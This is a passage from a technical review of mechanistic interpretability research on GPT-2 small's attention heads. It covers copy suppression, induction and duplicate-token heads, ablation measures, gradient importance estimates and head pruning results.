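Even the third pattern would leave a question open. A head in layer 0 reads only the token and position embeddings. L0H10 tends to attend to earlier copies of the current token or, when there are none, possibly to the current token itself. Its output would then be nearly the same each time a given token appeared, and later layers could have learned to treat it as part of that token's representation. Mean ablation would remove this part because it replaces the head's output with one average for all tokens.

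An experimenter could test this by replacing L0H10's output with its average for the current token. If the loss barely rose, the head would matter mainly for what it adds to each token's representation, not for information it takes from earlier in the text. Ablating L0H10 would then have removed a form of the token's identity that later layers had learned to use, even though the identity itself was still available from the original embedding.

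## How can a head with a clear job barely change the average loss?

Researchers have studied L10H7's effect on GPT-2 small's loss more closely than any other head's. L10H7 lowers the probability of words the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Yet removing its direct contribution to the output raises the average loss by only about 0.01 nats. The change is small because half of the head's benefit comes from 5% of tokens, it makes many other predictions worse, and another head can partly replace it.

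### Copy suppression in three steps

*Copy Suppression* illustrates L10H7's behaviour with the saying "All's fair in love and war". The model has read as far as "and":

1. Earlier components predict that the next token is "love", which has already appeared.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

The probabilities must add up to 1, so making "love" less likely makes every other token more likely, including "war". Without L10H7, the model completes "All's fair in love and" with "love", according to McDougall, Conmy and Rushing's research summary, *All's Fair in Love and Love*.

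The head's weights fit this description for most of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, if L10H7 attends only to that token, the token's own logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, if the head's query represents a prediction of that token, its attention score is highest for the same token. Many of the exceptions are words such as "of" and "the". Seeing one of these words doesn't make the same word much more likely to come next, so there may be little copying to correct.

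The head also suppresses words closely related to the one it attends to. For example, in a passage about private prisons, it attends to "prisons" and lowers the model's prediction of "prison".

### What removing L10H7 does to the loss

The 0.0102-nat rise in loss mentioned earlier comes from replacing only L10H7's direct contribution to the final output with its mean, on OpenWebText, where the intact model's loss was about 3.03 nats. Replacing only what later components receive from the head raised the loss by 0.0016 nats.

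Most of the effect is therefore direct. An increase of 0.0102 nats in average loss raises perplexity from about 20.7 to 20.9 and lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 4.83% to 4.78%.

### Frequency times effect

A head's average importance is a product:

average importance = share of tokens affected × average rise in loss on those tokens

If ablating a head helps on some tokens and hurts on others, the experimenter calculates this product for each group and adds the results, counting a fall in loss as negative. Very different heads can then have the same average:

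| Head (invented example) | Tokens affected | Change in loss on those tokens when ablated (nats) | Average rise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | 1% | +1.00 | 0.01 |
| Common and weak | 50% | +0.02 | 0.01 |
| Often helpful, often harmful | 50% and 40% | +0.12 and −0.125 | 0.01 |

Ablating the rare, strong head divides the correct token's probability by 2.7 on the tokens where the head matters. If those tokens occur independently, a 100-token passage has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the head would seem to do nothing there. The third head changes nine in ten predictions by at least 0.12 nats, but its helpful and harmful effects mostly cancel in the average.

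L10H7 has features of both the first and third heads. Half of its loss-reducing effect comes from 5% of tokens, so ablating it raises the loss on those tokens by about 0.10 nats on average (half of 0.0102, divided by 0.05). A rise of that size cuts the correct token's probability by about a tenth. The true figure is higher if the paper's "half" refers to the head's total benefit before subtracting the harm it does elsewhere.

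The researchers sampled completions from this 5% and checked whether copy suppression explained them. A token from earlier in the text had to meet three conditions: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, it was one of the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and it was one of the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most. To find the predictions, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at that point. Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions.

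### Why suppression also does harm

L10H7 cannot know whether a repeated word is wrong. A short calculation shows when suppressing it pays.

Suppose the earlier layers give the copied token a probability of q, and the head lowers its logit by s. The softmax total shrinks by a factor of

F = 1 − q + q e⁻ˢ

If some other token comes next, the loss falls by −ln F. If the copied token comes next, the loss rises by s + ln F. Let p be how often the copied token really does come next. The average change in loss is then

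p s + ln F ≈ (p − q) s for small s

Suppression lowers the average loss only if q is larger than p, meaning the earlier layers overestimate how often a repeat occurs. If q equaled p, any suppression would raise the average loss.

With invented values of q = 0.4 and s = 0.5, the loss falls by 0.17 nats when the copied token is wrong and rises by 0.33 nats when it is right. If the copied token is right 30% of the time, the average benefit is only 0.02 nats, even though the loss on each prediction changes by at least 0.17 nats. If this happens on one token in ten, the average benefit over all text is 0.002 nats.

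This trade-off may explain why L10H7 harms nearly as many predictions as it helps. Almost every other head in layers 9 to 11 also has a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions.

If the earlier layers predict repeats too often, a head that corrects them should make the model less overconfident. *Copy Suppression* tested this by comparing the model's probabilities with how often its predictions were right. The overconfidence score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads raise overconfidence through their direct effects, but L10H7 lowers it more noticeably than any other head. It also spreads probability over more tokens, while most heads concentrate it.

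The paper also says that removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident overall. This probably has the direction reversed, because the paper's chart shows that the head lowers overconfidence, so removing it should make the model more confident.

The head may have formed to reduce overconfidence, but the researchers also suggest that negative heads form to correct crude copying by earlier layers. Another possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, which pushes it to predict the current token again. But weaker copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so this can't be the whole explanation. In three Pythia models, *Copying Before Suppression* found that copying develops before suppression. This order is consistent with suppression correcting crude copying, but also with it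 correcting overconfidence caused by copying.

### What the 76.9% measures

The 76.9% figure given earlier comes from deleting everything L10H7 does apart from copy suppression. At each position, the researchers first identified the earlier tokens that the model was predicting. In detail, they kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next. From each of these, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the result with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

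share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left ÷ divergence with the direct effect ablated)

A share of 76.9% means that predictions with the reduced head diverged from the intact model's 23.1% as much as predictions with the head ablated. Restricting only which tokens the head reads from preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so more of the unexplained behaviour lies in what the head writes. The explanation accounted for more of the effect, 88.1%, on the 1% of completions that ablation changed most.

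The percentage doesn't mean that L10H7 performs copy suppression on 76.9% of tokens, or that anyone can predict when it will. The paper states that it doesn't explain when the head activates or how strongly.

A head could also score above 50% on this measure without copy suppression being its main role, since many other heads in layers 9 to 11 keep more than half of their effect under parts of the same procedure. L10H7 still scores highest on the full version.

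In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the part of the residual stream that directly represents a prediction of each earlier token. This preserved just 25% of the effect. The figure rose to 61% when they included related words and fitted two adjustments for every token in the vocabulary. They call their incomplete understanding of the head's query input the project's main limitation. They can describe which tokens L10H7 attends to much better than they can explain what in the residual stream makes it attend to them.

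### How L11H10 fills in

L11H10, in the next layer, also performs copy suppression. In the intact model, L10H7 has usually weakened a copied prediction before L11H10 reads it. Removing L10H7 completely lets the prediction reach L11H10 at full strength, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

The small indirect effect of 0.0016 nats partly reflects this relationship. In that experiment, L10H7 still lowered the copied token's logit in the final output, but later components received its average output instead of its actual output. L11H10 therefore responded as if the suppression hadn't happened and suppressed the token again. Leaving the connection from L10H7 to L11H10 intact halved the rise in loss to 0.0008 nats. The divergence was about 0.003 nats in both versions, so the extra suppression affected the loss much more than the size of the change in predictions.

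The direct effect of 0.0102 nats doesn't include any compensation by L11H10, because L11H10 still received L10H7's normal output during that measurement. If L10H7 were removed completely, L11H10 would compensate, so the loss would probably rise by less than 0.0118 nats, the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also account for part of the self-repair on the IOI task, because ablating the name movers leaves them less to suppress. Their combined share of the repair was 39%, where each later component's share is the change in its contribution to the logit difference divided by the sum of all such changes.

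To check the cause, the researchers replaced only the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from sentences with unrelated names. L10H7 then gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than "John" on average, and L11H10 gave them almost equal attention. The backup name movers, by contrast, normally attend less to a name that the name movers are copying, so ablating the name movers makes the backups attend to it more and raise its logit. The 39% applies to ablating three particular heads on one task, and the share could be very different on ordinary text.

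### When copying is always wrong

L10H7 and L11H10 matter far more on text where repeating an earlier word is always a mistake. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model usually repeated the false answer and gave the true one on 4.13% of prompts. Ablating both heads together reduced this to 0.65%. Among the heads that directly favoured the true answer over the false one, L10H7 supplied 33% of the total contribution and L11H10 supplied 37%.

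Both heads attend to the false answer and lower its logit, without doing much to raise the true one. A reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed this. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment with a range of settings. In both heads, they multiplied the attention weight from the last token to the false answer by a chosen factor:

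| Factor | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

Changing random heads in the same layers by factors of up to 10 left the model mostly repeating the false answer, so the improvement depends on these particular heads. At a factor of 100, the model usually produced neither answer.

Campregher and colleagues found evidence that the improvement does not come from better recall of facts. In 62% of the prompts, the true answer was already part of the subject's name, as "Apple" is in "Apple Watch". With a factor of 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. When the researchers replaced the false statement with a true one, so that copying gave the right answer, strengthening the heads lowered the model's accuracy to less than 90% with a factor of 5 and less than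 70% with a factor of 10.

These prompts change both parts of the frequency calculation. The copied answer is always wrong, so suppression helps on every prompt, whereas ordinary text contains both correct and incorrect repeats. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying is always right, L10H7 suppresses the correct continuation more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small, so ablating it there should lower the loss.

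## Are the named heads the ones that matter most for loss?

A head's name is a poor guide to how much GPT-2 small's loss depends on that head. L10H7 has one of the best-understood functions in the model but a small effect on average loss. L0H10 has the largest effect in Ryu's sweep, but its name, "duplicate-token head", doesn't explain why. Four of the five heads that matter most in Huang's copying test aren't among the 29 named heads. But the evidence covers only some of the named heads, and much of it comes from short artificial texts.

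### How heads get their names

Many heads are named for their attention patterns on text with a known structure, such as repeated random tokens. These patterns don't depend on the head's value and output matrices, so a head can be named even if the vector it writes has almost no effect on the loss.

Other heads were named in studies of narrow tasks. The IOI study measured the difference between the logits of two names. That measure would miss a head that makes a name more likely than a verb, because such a head raises both names' logits. The head could still lower the loss a great deal.

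A newer method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small. Its input z is the 768 numbers that the layer's 12 heads produce before the output matrix, and it learns the approximation

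z ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction known as a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Most layers have a dictionary of 24,576 features, of which only 3 to 21 are active at a typical position. To connect features to heads, the researchers cut each dᵢ into 12 blocks of 64 numbers, one per head. A head's share of a feature is the length of its block divided by the total length of all 12 blocks. They then describe each head by the ten features in which it has the largest shares. A head could have almost all of a feature that is active on one token in a million, so a large share doesn't imply a large effect on the loss.

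None of these methods selects heads for their effect on average loss. If being named were unrelated to importance, the five most important heads would include, on average, one of the 29 named heads.

### Duplicate-token heads

The named duplicate-token heads are L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0. *The Anxiety of Influence* tested all 144 heads on sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". For each head, it divided the attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence by the attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. Only four heads had a ratio above 3: L0H1 (146), L0H5 (74), L1H11 (53) and L3H0 (51).

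The fifth-highest ratio was 2.7, so L0H10's ratio was at most 2.7. On this test, L0H10 barely qualifies for its name, while L0H5 and L1H11, which the IOI study didn't name, qualify easily.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee an effect on the loss either. Under mean ablation, L0H1 matters most of the four, while L3H0's effect is close to zero. L3H0 may not be a duplicate-token head at all, since it ranked only 50th in a separate duplicate-token ranking of the 144 heads, where L0H5 was first and L0H1 second. But Kissane and colleagues found that eight of L3H0's top ten features respond to repeated tokens, so whether it counts as a duplicate-token head depends on the test.

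L0H1 is a named head that affects the loss, but perhaps not through the function it is named for. If it only marked repeated words, ablating it should do little harm on sentences without repeats, yet perplexity rose by 5.6% on those sentences and by 3.8% on sentences with repeats. This argument has two weaknesses. First, the sentences without repeats avoid repeating content words but can still repeat words such as "the". Second, knowing that a word is new is also useful. The ablation replaces L0H1's output with its mean over new and repeated words, which could give later layers a weak false signal that a new word is a repeat.

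The autoencoder features are some independent evidence that L0H1 has a second role. Its top six features are all variants of one that responds to "of", which has no obvious connection to detecting repeats.

### A copying test without induction heads at the top

None of the top five heads on Huang's copying test in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10) is a standard induction head. The test should favour induction heads, because they complete a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Only one of the five, L0H10, is among the 29 named heads, which is the number expected by chance.

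Huang also tested whether these five heads matter specifically for copying. For any set of five heads, specificity is the average effect of ablating one of them on copying minus the average effect on addition problems. Huang compared the chosen set with 1,000 random sets:

| Run | Specificity of the top five (nats) | Random sets with at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| 200 examples | 0.139 | 8% (p = 0.078) |
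| 500 examples | 0.056 | 27% (p = 0.274) |

The second run, which Huang had committed to in advance, weakened the case for specificity. The same procedure did find specific heads in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001), so it can detect specificity. In GPT-2 small, zeroing these five heads probably harms prediction in general.

Induction heads may still matter for copying, because Huang removed one head at a time and several heads can do the same job. Kissane and colleagues compared L5H1 and L5H5, the two induction heads in layer 5 that attend most strongly to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. They varied how many tokens before the prediction matched the earlier text. With one matching token, L5H5 put about 70% of its attention on the token that should come next, while L5H1 put less than 30% there. With two or more, L5H1 also put over 70% there.

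They found the same difference in real text. When they edited passages with a long match so that only one token still matched, L5H1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. Huang's sequences always have three matching words, so both heads should attend to the right answer, and removing either one leaves the other in place.

### Removing induction heads together

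Wang removed the induction heads as a group. The test again used blocks of random tokens followed by a copy, and the measure of copying was

copying gain = average loss in the first block − average loss in the second

Replacing the outputs of the top five induction heads with their means removed 60.8% of this gain. The heads' name is therefore accurate, but other components must provide the remaining 39.2%. Some of these may be weaker induction heads, since *The Anxiety of Influence* counted 16 induction heads in GPT-2 small, in layers 5 to 11.

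To look for the rest of the mechanism, Wang grouped heads using only their weights. For an earlier head that writes to the residual stream through a matrix W, and a later head that reads from it through a matrix R, the strength of their connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C is large when the later head is most sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes most strongly. Wang kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections, those that were unusually strong for their type and distance. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five communities.

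One community has 30 heads, including all five top induction heads, L4H11 and two of the three name movers. Freezing all 30 at their mean outputs removed 94.7% of the copying gain. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community removed a median of 1.9% across five sets.

Wang concludes that the other 25 heads contain redundant mechanisms for copying, even though each has almost no effect alone. Not all 25 need to contribute to produce this result, however. L4H11 supplies information to the top induction heads, so freezing it alone could impair any weaker induction heads that also depend on it.

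Freezing the five induction heads had a much smaller effect on ordinary text. It raised loss on the Pile by 0.09 nats, an average of about 0.018 nats per head, which is less than the rise for L4H11 alone. L0H1's effect was larger than either, though on different text. All of these figures come from mean ablation, so they can't be compared directly with Huang's or Ryu's.

### Function-vector heads

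The IOI study and the copying tests both miss function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of each word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2.

The search for function-vector heads started by averaging each head's output over prompts with ten worked examples of a task. This average was then inserted while the model ran on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. A head's score was how much this helped the model give the right answer.

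Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads (1 to 29 heads in GPT-2 small), choosing those with the highest induction scores or the highest function-vector scores. They measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples, and also the token-loss difference, which is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, including GPT-2 small, ablating either type of head changed the token-loss difference no more than ablating random heads did. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed it more than ablating function-vector heads did.

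The result for small models is compatible with Wang's 0.09 nats, because it concerns the difference in loss between early and late tokens, not the average loss. Suppose the loss is 3.4 nats on the 50th token and 3.0 on the 500th. If an ablation adds 0.1 to both, the average loss rises by 0.1, but the difference is still 0.4. The result does suggest that GPT-2 small's induction heads aren't the reason it predicts better late in a text than early on.

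Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the effects were similar. Heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so ablating the top induction heads often removes heads that also carry task information. When the top function-vector heads were left in place, ablating induction heads in models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Effects that earlier experiments attributed to induction may therefore have come from something else the same heads were doing.

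### Plausibility heads

Ryu's study directly compares how well a head seems to do a job with how much the model depends on it. The test sentences resemble "Sue remembered the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered". Plates and cups both shatter, but other versions replace one or both with something that doesn't, such as a letter or a tie.

Ryu first checked how often each head attended more from the verb to the plausible noun than to the implausible one. A head qualified if it did so more than 70% of the time, both for the noun the verb applies to (the plate) and for the unrelated noun (the cup). Ryu reports that eighteen heads qualified but lists nineteen, including L0H10. The best were L1H6 and L5H10, both at 95%, and neither is among the 29 named heads.

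This measure counts a head as correct even if it gives the plausible noun 0.2% of its attention and the implausible one 0.1%. Some of the heads may also respond to similarity in general, not plausibility. *The Anxiety of Influence* found that four of them, L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0, attend more to earlier words whose embeddings are more similar to the current word's. "Plate" may simply be more similar to "shattered" than "letter" is. L5H10 probably responds to the topic of the text, since its top ten autoencoder features all do.

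Ryu then zeroed heads and measured the plausibility effect, which is how much more surprising the verb is after an implausible noun than after a plausible one:

| Heads removed | Effect of the verb's own noun (bits) | Effect of the unrelated noun (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 1.57 |
| All plausibility heads | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 18 random heads (average of 100 sets) | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| L0H10 only | 1.29 | 1.40 |

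Removing L0H10 alone eliminated almost three quarters of the effect of the verb's own noun, although L0H10 was not among the best detectors. When Ryu removed the plausibility heads one by one, starting with the most accurate, this effect fell sharply only when L0H10 was removed. Removing L0H10 also caused a sharp drop when the order was random. The 0.77 and 1.29 bits in the table have standard errors of 0.53 and 0.61, so the experiment can't show that the rest of the set added anything for the verb's own noun. The effect of the unrelated noun declined more gradually, which suggests that several heads contribute to it.

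This fits Ryu's view that L0H10 supports prediction in general, since a model that has become worse at predicting verbs is less able to tell plausible verbs from implausible ones. Removing random heads also halved the effect of the verb's own noun.

### Name movers and S-inhibition heads

The IOI study and Kissane and colleagues analysed the name movers and S-inhibition heads on IOI sentences, but neither reports how much removing one of these heads raises the loss on ordinary text. Wang ablated 24 heads together, which raised the loss on the Pile by 0.21 nats. Those 24 included two of the three name movers but not the third, so removing just those two would probably raise the loss by less than 0.21 nats.

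The name movers' task may still be common in ordinary text. In a random sample of features from the later layers, Kissane and colleagues found relatively many that predict names that appeared earlier in the text, with L9H6 and L9H9 as the main contributors. They suggest moving names could account for a surprisingly large part of what late attention layers do.

In the partial sweep from *Copy Suppression*, L8H10 has an unusually large direct effect on general text for an S-inhibition head. On IOI, it acts mainly indirectly, by changing where the name movers attend. Its direct effect on general text must therefore come from something other than S-inhibition.

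The information that S-inhibition heads use may also be more specific to the test sentences than their name suggests. Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and" in phrases like "John and Mary", 93% of the logit difference remained, on a scale where zeroing these outputs leaves none. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. So this part of the circuit depends heavily on whether the repeated name came before or after "and", information that may be useful much less often in ordinary text.

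### Two explanations for the mismatch

One explanation is that the names are accurate but average loss barely reflects what the heads do. The induction heads fit this well, since freezing five of them destroyed most of the copying gain but added only 0.09 nats to the loss on the Pile. L10H7 fits it too. Changing a whole layer's attention output can also damage a particular ability with little effect on average loss. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 0 with its autoencoder reconstruction, the loss rose by only about 1% as much as when they zeroed that output, but the logit difference on IOI fell noticeably.

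The other explanation is that the catalogue of named heads misses what the loss depends on most. Four of Huang's top five heads have no established name, and L0H10's name doesn't account for its effect on plausibility or on Andersen's story. The first two layers seem to contain most of the heads whose removal does the most damage, but only 2 of their 24 heads are named, compared with 27 of the 120 in later layers.

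Both explanations can be right, the first for the middle and late layers and the second for the early ones. But the evidence for the second comes almost entirely from zero ablation. If zeroing L0H10 or L0H7 raises loss mainly by removing a nearly constant vector, these heads may have no important function that is missing from the catalogue. Repeating Huang's ranking with mean ablation would test this. The catalogue would have a serious gap if the same early heads still ranked highest, but a much smaller one if induction heads replaced them.

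### The 2024 inspection of all 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues tried to describe all 144 heads, named or not. For each head, they examined the ten features with the largest shares and looked for a common theme. Their published table describes 43 notable heads, 14 of which are among the 29 named heads. The other 29 are new, so the two lists together cover 58 heads, or 40% of the model's heads.

The new descriptions often differ from the names that the IOI study gave:

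| Head | Name from the IOI study | Theme of its main features |
|---|---|---|
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | Phrases of reasoning and justification, such as "because" |
| L9H9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | Specific concepts, such as what is happening to time |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties, such as "up" and "full" |
| L10H6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
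| L10H10 | Backup name mover | Completing words that begin with a capital letter |

Only L9H9's features match its name. The others probably have several functions, including IOI. Of the 144 heads, 118 had features with several unrelated themes, and only 14 had ten features that all seemed related. Unrelated features can show that a head has several functions, but ten related features are weaker evidence that it has only one, because an eleventh might not fit the theme.

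The researchers used ablation to confirm that one head performs more than one task. L10H2, another backup name mover, had features for copying digits (as in "Image 2/8… Image 5/8") and for completing web addresses. The researchers wrote artificial text for each task and ablated each head in layer 10. Ablating L10H2 had the largest effect on the loss in both tasks. This links the head's described tasks to the loss, but only on text designed for those tasks and only relative to the other 11 heads in the layer.

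The inspection leaves L0H10 unexplained. The researchers put the top features of all 144 heads online, but the table of notable heads doesn't include L0H10 or any of Huang's other four top heads. This could be a coincidence, since five heads chosen at random would all be missing from the table about one time in six.

The method could also miss what matters most about such a head. If L0H10's output is nearly the same on every text, the autoencoder can store it in the constant b, where it isn't part of any feature. The features would then describe only the small variations, even if removing the constant causes most of the increase in loss. If other heads in the layer contribute to the same feature, L0H10's share of it would also be lower, which could keep that feature out of the head's top ten.

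With only about three active features per position, the layer 0 autoencoder recovers 99% of the loss that zeroing the layer's attention output adds. The autoencoders for the other layers recover between 76% and 90%. Many of the layer 0 features respond to a single token or a pair of tokens. So the 12 heads in layer 0, including L0H10, seem to write a constant plus a little information about the current token and its neighbours.

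Kissane and colleagues measured the 99% recovery against zeroing, so it doesn't show how much comes from the features and how much from the constant b. If later layers mainly depend on the constant, b alone would recover most of the loss. Setting every feature in the layer 0 autoencoder to zero, keeping only b, and measuring the loss on ordinary text would test this.

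## How many heads can be removed together?

When researchers removed the 43 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with the smallest query weights all at once, the model's perplexity on simple stories doubled. When they removed 43 heads at random, it rose twelvefold. How many heads the model can lose therefore depends on which ones are removed. Single-head effects are an unreliable way to choose them, because the effect of removing several heads together isn't the sum of their individual effects.

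### The 2019 pruning experiments

Research on removing many heads began with models other than GPT-2 small. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested an English-to-French translation model and BERT, a model that reads text in both directions and has 144 heads, the same number as GPT-2 small. They first zeroed one head at a time. The translation model uses 96 heads to read the English sentence. Zeroing a head changed translation quality significantly for only eight of them, and for four of those eight, quality improved.

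They then removed heads cumulatively, 10% at a time. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm. Removing more made performance drop sharply. Translation scores and accuracy can miss small changes in probability, so each model's loss may have started rising before those points.

Models seem to develop this tolerance for losing heads during training. When Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model at different stages of its training, the early versions got worse in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass through the data onwards, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score after losing up to 40% of its heads.

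In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed a much larger share of heads from an English-to-Russian model. They cut 38 of the 48 heads (79%) in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality. They gave each head a gate that could close completely, and penalised the expected number of open gates. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) explains that the model keeps training as the gates close, so the remaining heads can take over the work of those removed. The 79% therefore shows how few heads the task needs after retraining, and isn't comparable with the 20% that Michel and colleagues removed from a finished model.

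Voita and colleagues also found that heads with a recognisable linguistic role were the last to be pruned. Pruning GPT-2 small by query weights gave nearly the opposite result.

### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

To choose which heads to remove, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output r by a number ξ. The head is intact when ξ is 1 and zero-ablated when ξ is 0. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss L with respect to ξ, at ξ = 1, is rᵀ ∂L/∂r. Following that slope in a straight line from 1 down to 0 gives a first-order estimate of zero ablation:

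L(0) − L(1) ≈ −rᵀ ∂L/∂r

One forward and one backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every head. The score that Michel and colleagues used is the average size of the slope, ignoring its sign:

I = E |rᵀ ∂L/∂r|

They found the absolute value crucial, because without it positive and negative slopes on different examples cancel. At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes would cancel completely, because training could have rescaled each head's output matrix by any factor ξ. The signed estimate would then predict that removing any head leaves the loss unchanged.

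Taking absolute values avoids that problem but changes what the score measures. A head that lowers the loss on half of all tokens and raises it equally on the other half gets a high score, even if removing it leaves the average loss unchanged. L10H7, which harms almost as many predictions as it helps, would probably rank higher by this score than by its effect on average loss. Michel and colleagues also normalised the scores within each layer. In GPT-2 small, this could hide how much more the most important heads in the first two layers matter than those in other layers.

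The straight line can also be a poor approximation. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and one head supplies the correct token's entire lead of 8 logits. Removing the head raises the loss from ln(1 + e⁻⁸), or about 0.0003 nats, to 0.693 nats. But the loss barely changes near ξ = 1, because the model already gives the correct token almost all the probability, so the first-order estimate of the increase is 0.0027 nats, which is more than 250 times too small.

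A quadratic estimate adds the curvature of the loss:

L(0) − L(1) ≈ −rᵀ ∂L/∂r + ½ rᵀ H r

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the average slope is near zero, nearly all of the estimated average increase in loss comes from the curvature term. In the two-token example, the quadratic estimate is 0.013 nats, which is better but still about 50 times too small. Gradient scores can still rank heads usefully, perhaps because the average squared slope equals the average curvature when a model's probabilities are accurate.

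### Why single-head effects don't add

Suppose removing heads A and B changes their outputs by δ_A and δ_B. To second order, the cost of removing both is

cost(A and B) ≈ cost(A) + cost(B) + δ_Aᵀ H_AB δ_B

The last term measures how the loss responds to the two changes together. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives a general version of the quadratic estimate for components in the same layer and shows that separate scores add up if terms like this one are zero. They usually aren't, as these invented examples show:

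| Relation between the heads (invented) | Remove A (nats) | Remove B (nats) | Sum (nats) | Remove both (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head can do the job alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B needs A's output to do the job | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both removals push later layers the same way | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| The removals push later layers in opposite ways | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

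If the two heads are redundant, removing either one alone does little damage, but removing both does much more. If one head depends on the other, adding their separate losses counts the same loss twice. In the third row, removing both heads doubles the shift, and the loss grows with the square of the shift, so the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses.

GPT-2 small has examples of at least the first two relations. The name movers and their backups can partly replace one another, and the induction heads depend on L4H11.

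A ranking by single-head effects would put both redundant heads at the top of the list for removal. The usual remedy is to measure again after each removal. Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers*, define the damage from removing head j, when the heads in S are already gone, as

damage(j, given S) = L(without S and j) − L(without S)

Once A is gone, removing B does 0.50 nats of damage, so the procedure keeps B. But it can still miss good combinations. When one head depends on the other, removing the second after the first does no further damage, yet neither looks like a good head to remove first.

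There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 43 heads from 144, too many to test them all. Removing the least damaging head 43 times in a row would take 5,289 measurements, or about seven hours at the speed assumed earlier for a single-head sweep. Larger models would need much more computation. Ameen and Vadera reduce the computation with a bandit method, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines, which takes more measurements of the heads that look safest to remove. Across eight families of language and vision models, including GPT-2, it usually did less damage than a simpler step-by-step search. The evidence is modest, though, because only six of the 28 comparisons that the paper highlights remained significant after correction for the 116 tests.

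### Removing 30%, 50% and 70% of the heads

Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed heads from GPT-2 small in two ways. In one, they ranked all 144 heads by the size of their query weights (the square root of the sum of squares) and removed those with the smallest. In the other, they removed the same share of heads from every layer, chosen at random. They measured perplexity on 1,000 sequences from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories.

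| Heads removed | Perplexity, smallest query weights | Rise in loss (nats) | Perplexity, random heads | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.54 | 0 | 11.54 | 0 |
| 30% (about 43) | 23.37 | 0.71 | 140.10 | 2.50 |
| 50% (72) | 41.24 | 1.27 | 140.65 | 2.50 |
| 70% (about 101) | 83.79 | 1.98 | 538.39 | 3.84 |

Removing heads in order of the weight ranking raises the loss by an average of 0.016 nats per head for the first 43 heads, 0.020 for the next 29 and 0.024 for the 29 after that. The increase per head grows slowly, without the sharp drop in performance that Michel and colleagues saw. Removing the 72 heads with the smallest weights raises the loss about as much as removing L0H10 alone did on Andersen's story, though the texts are different.

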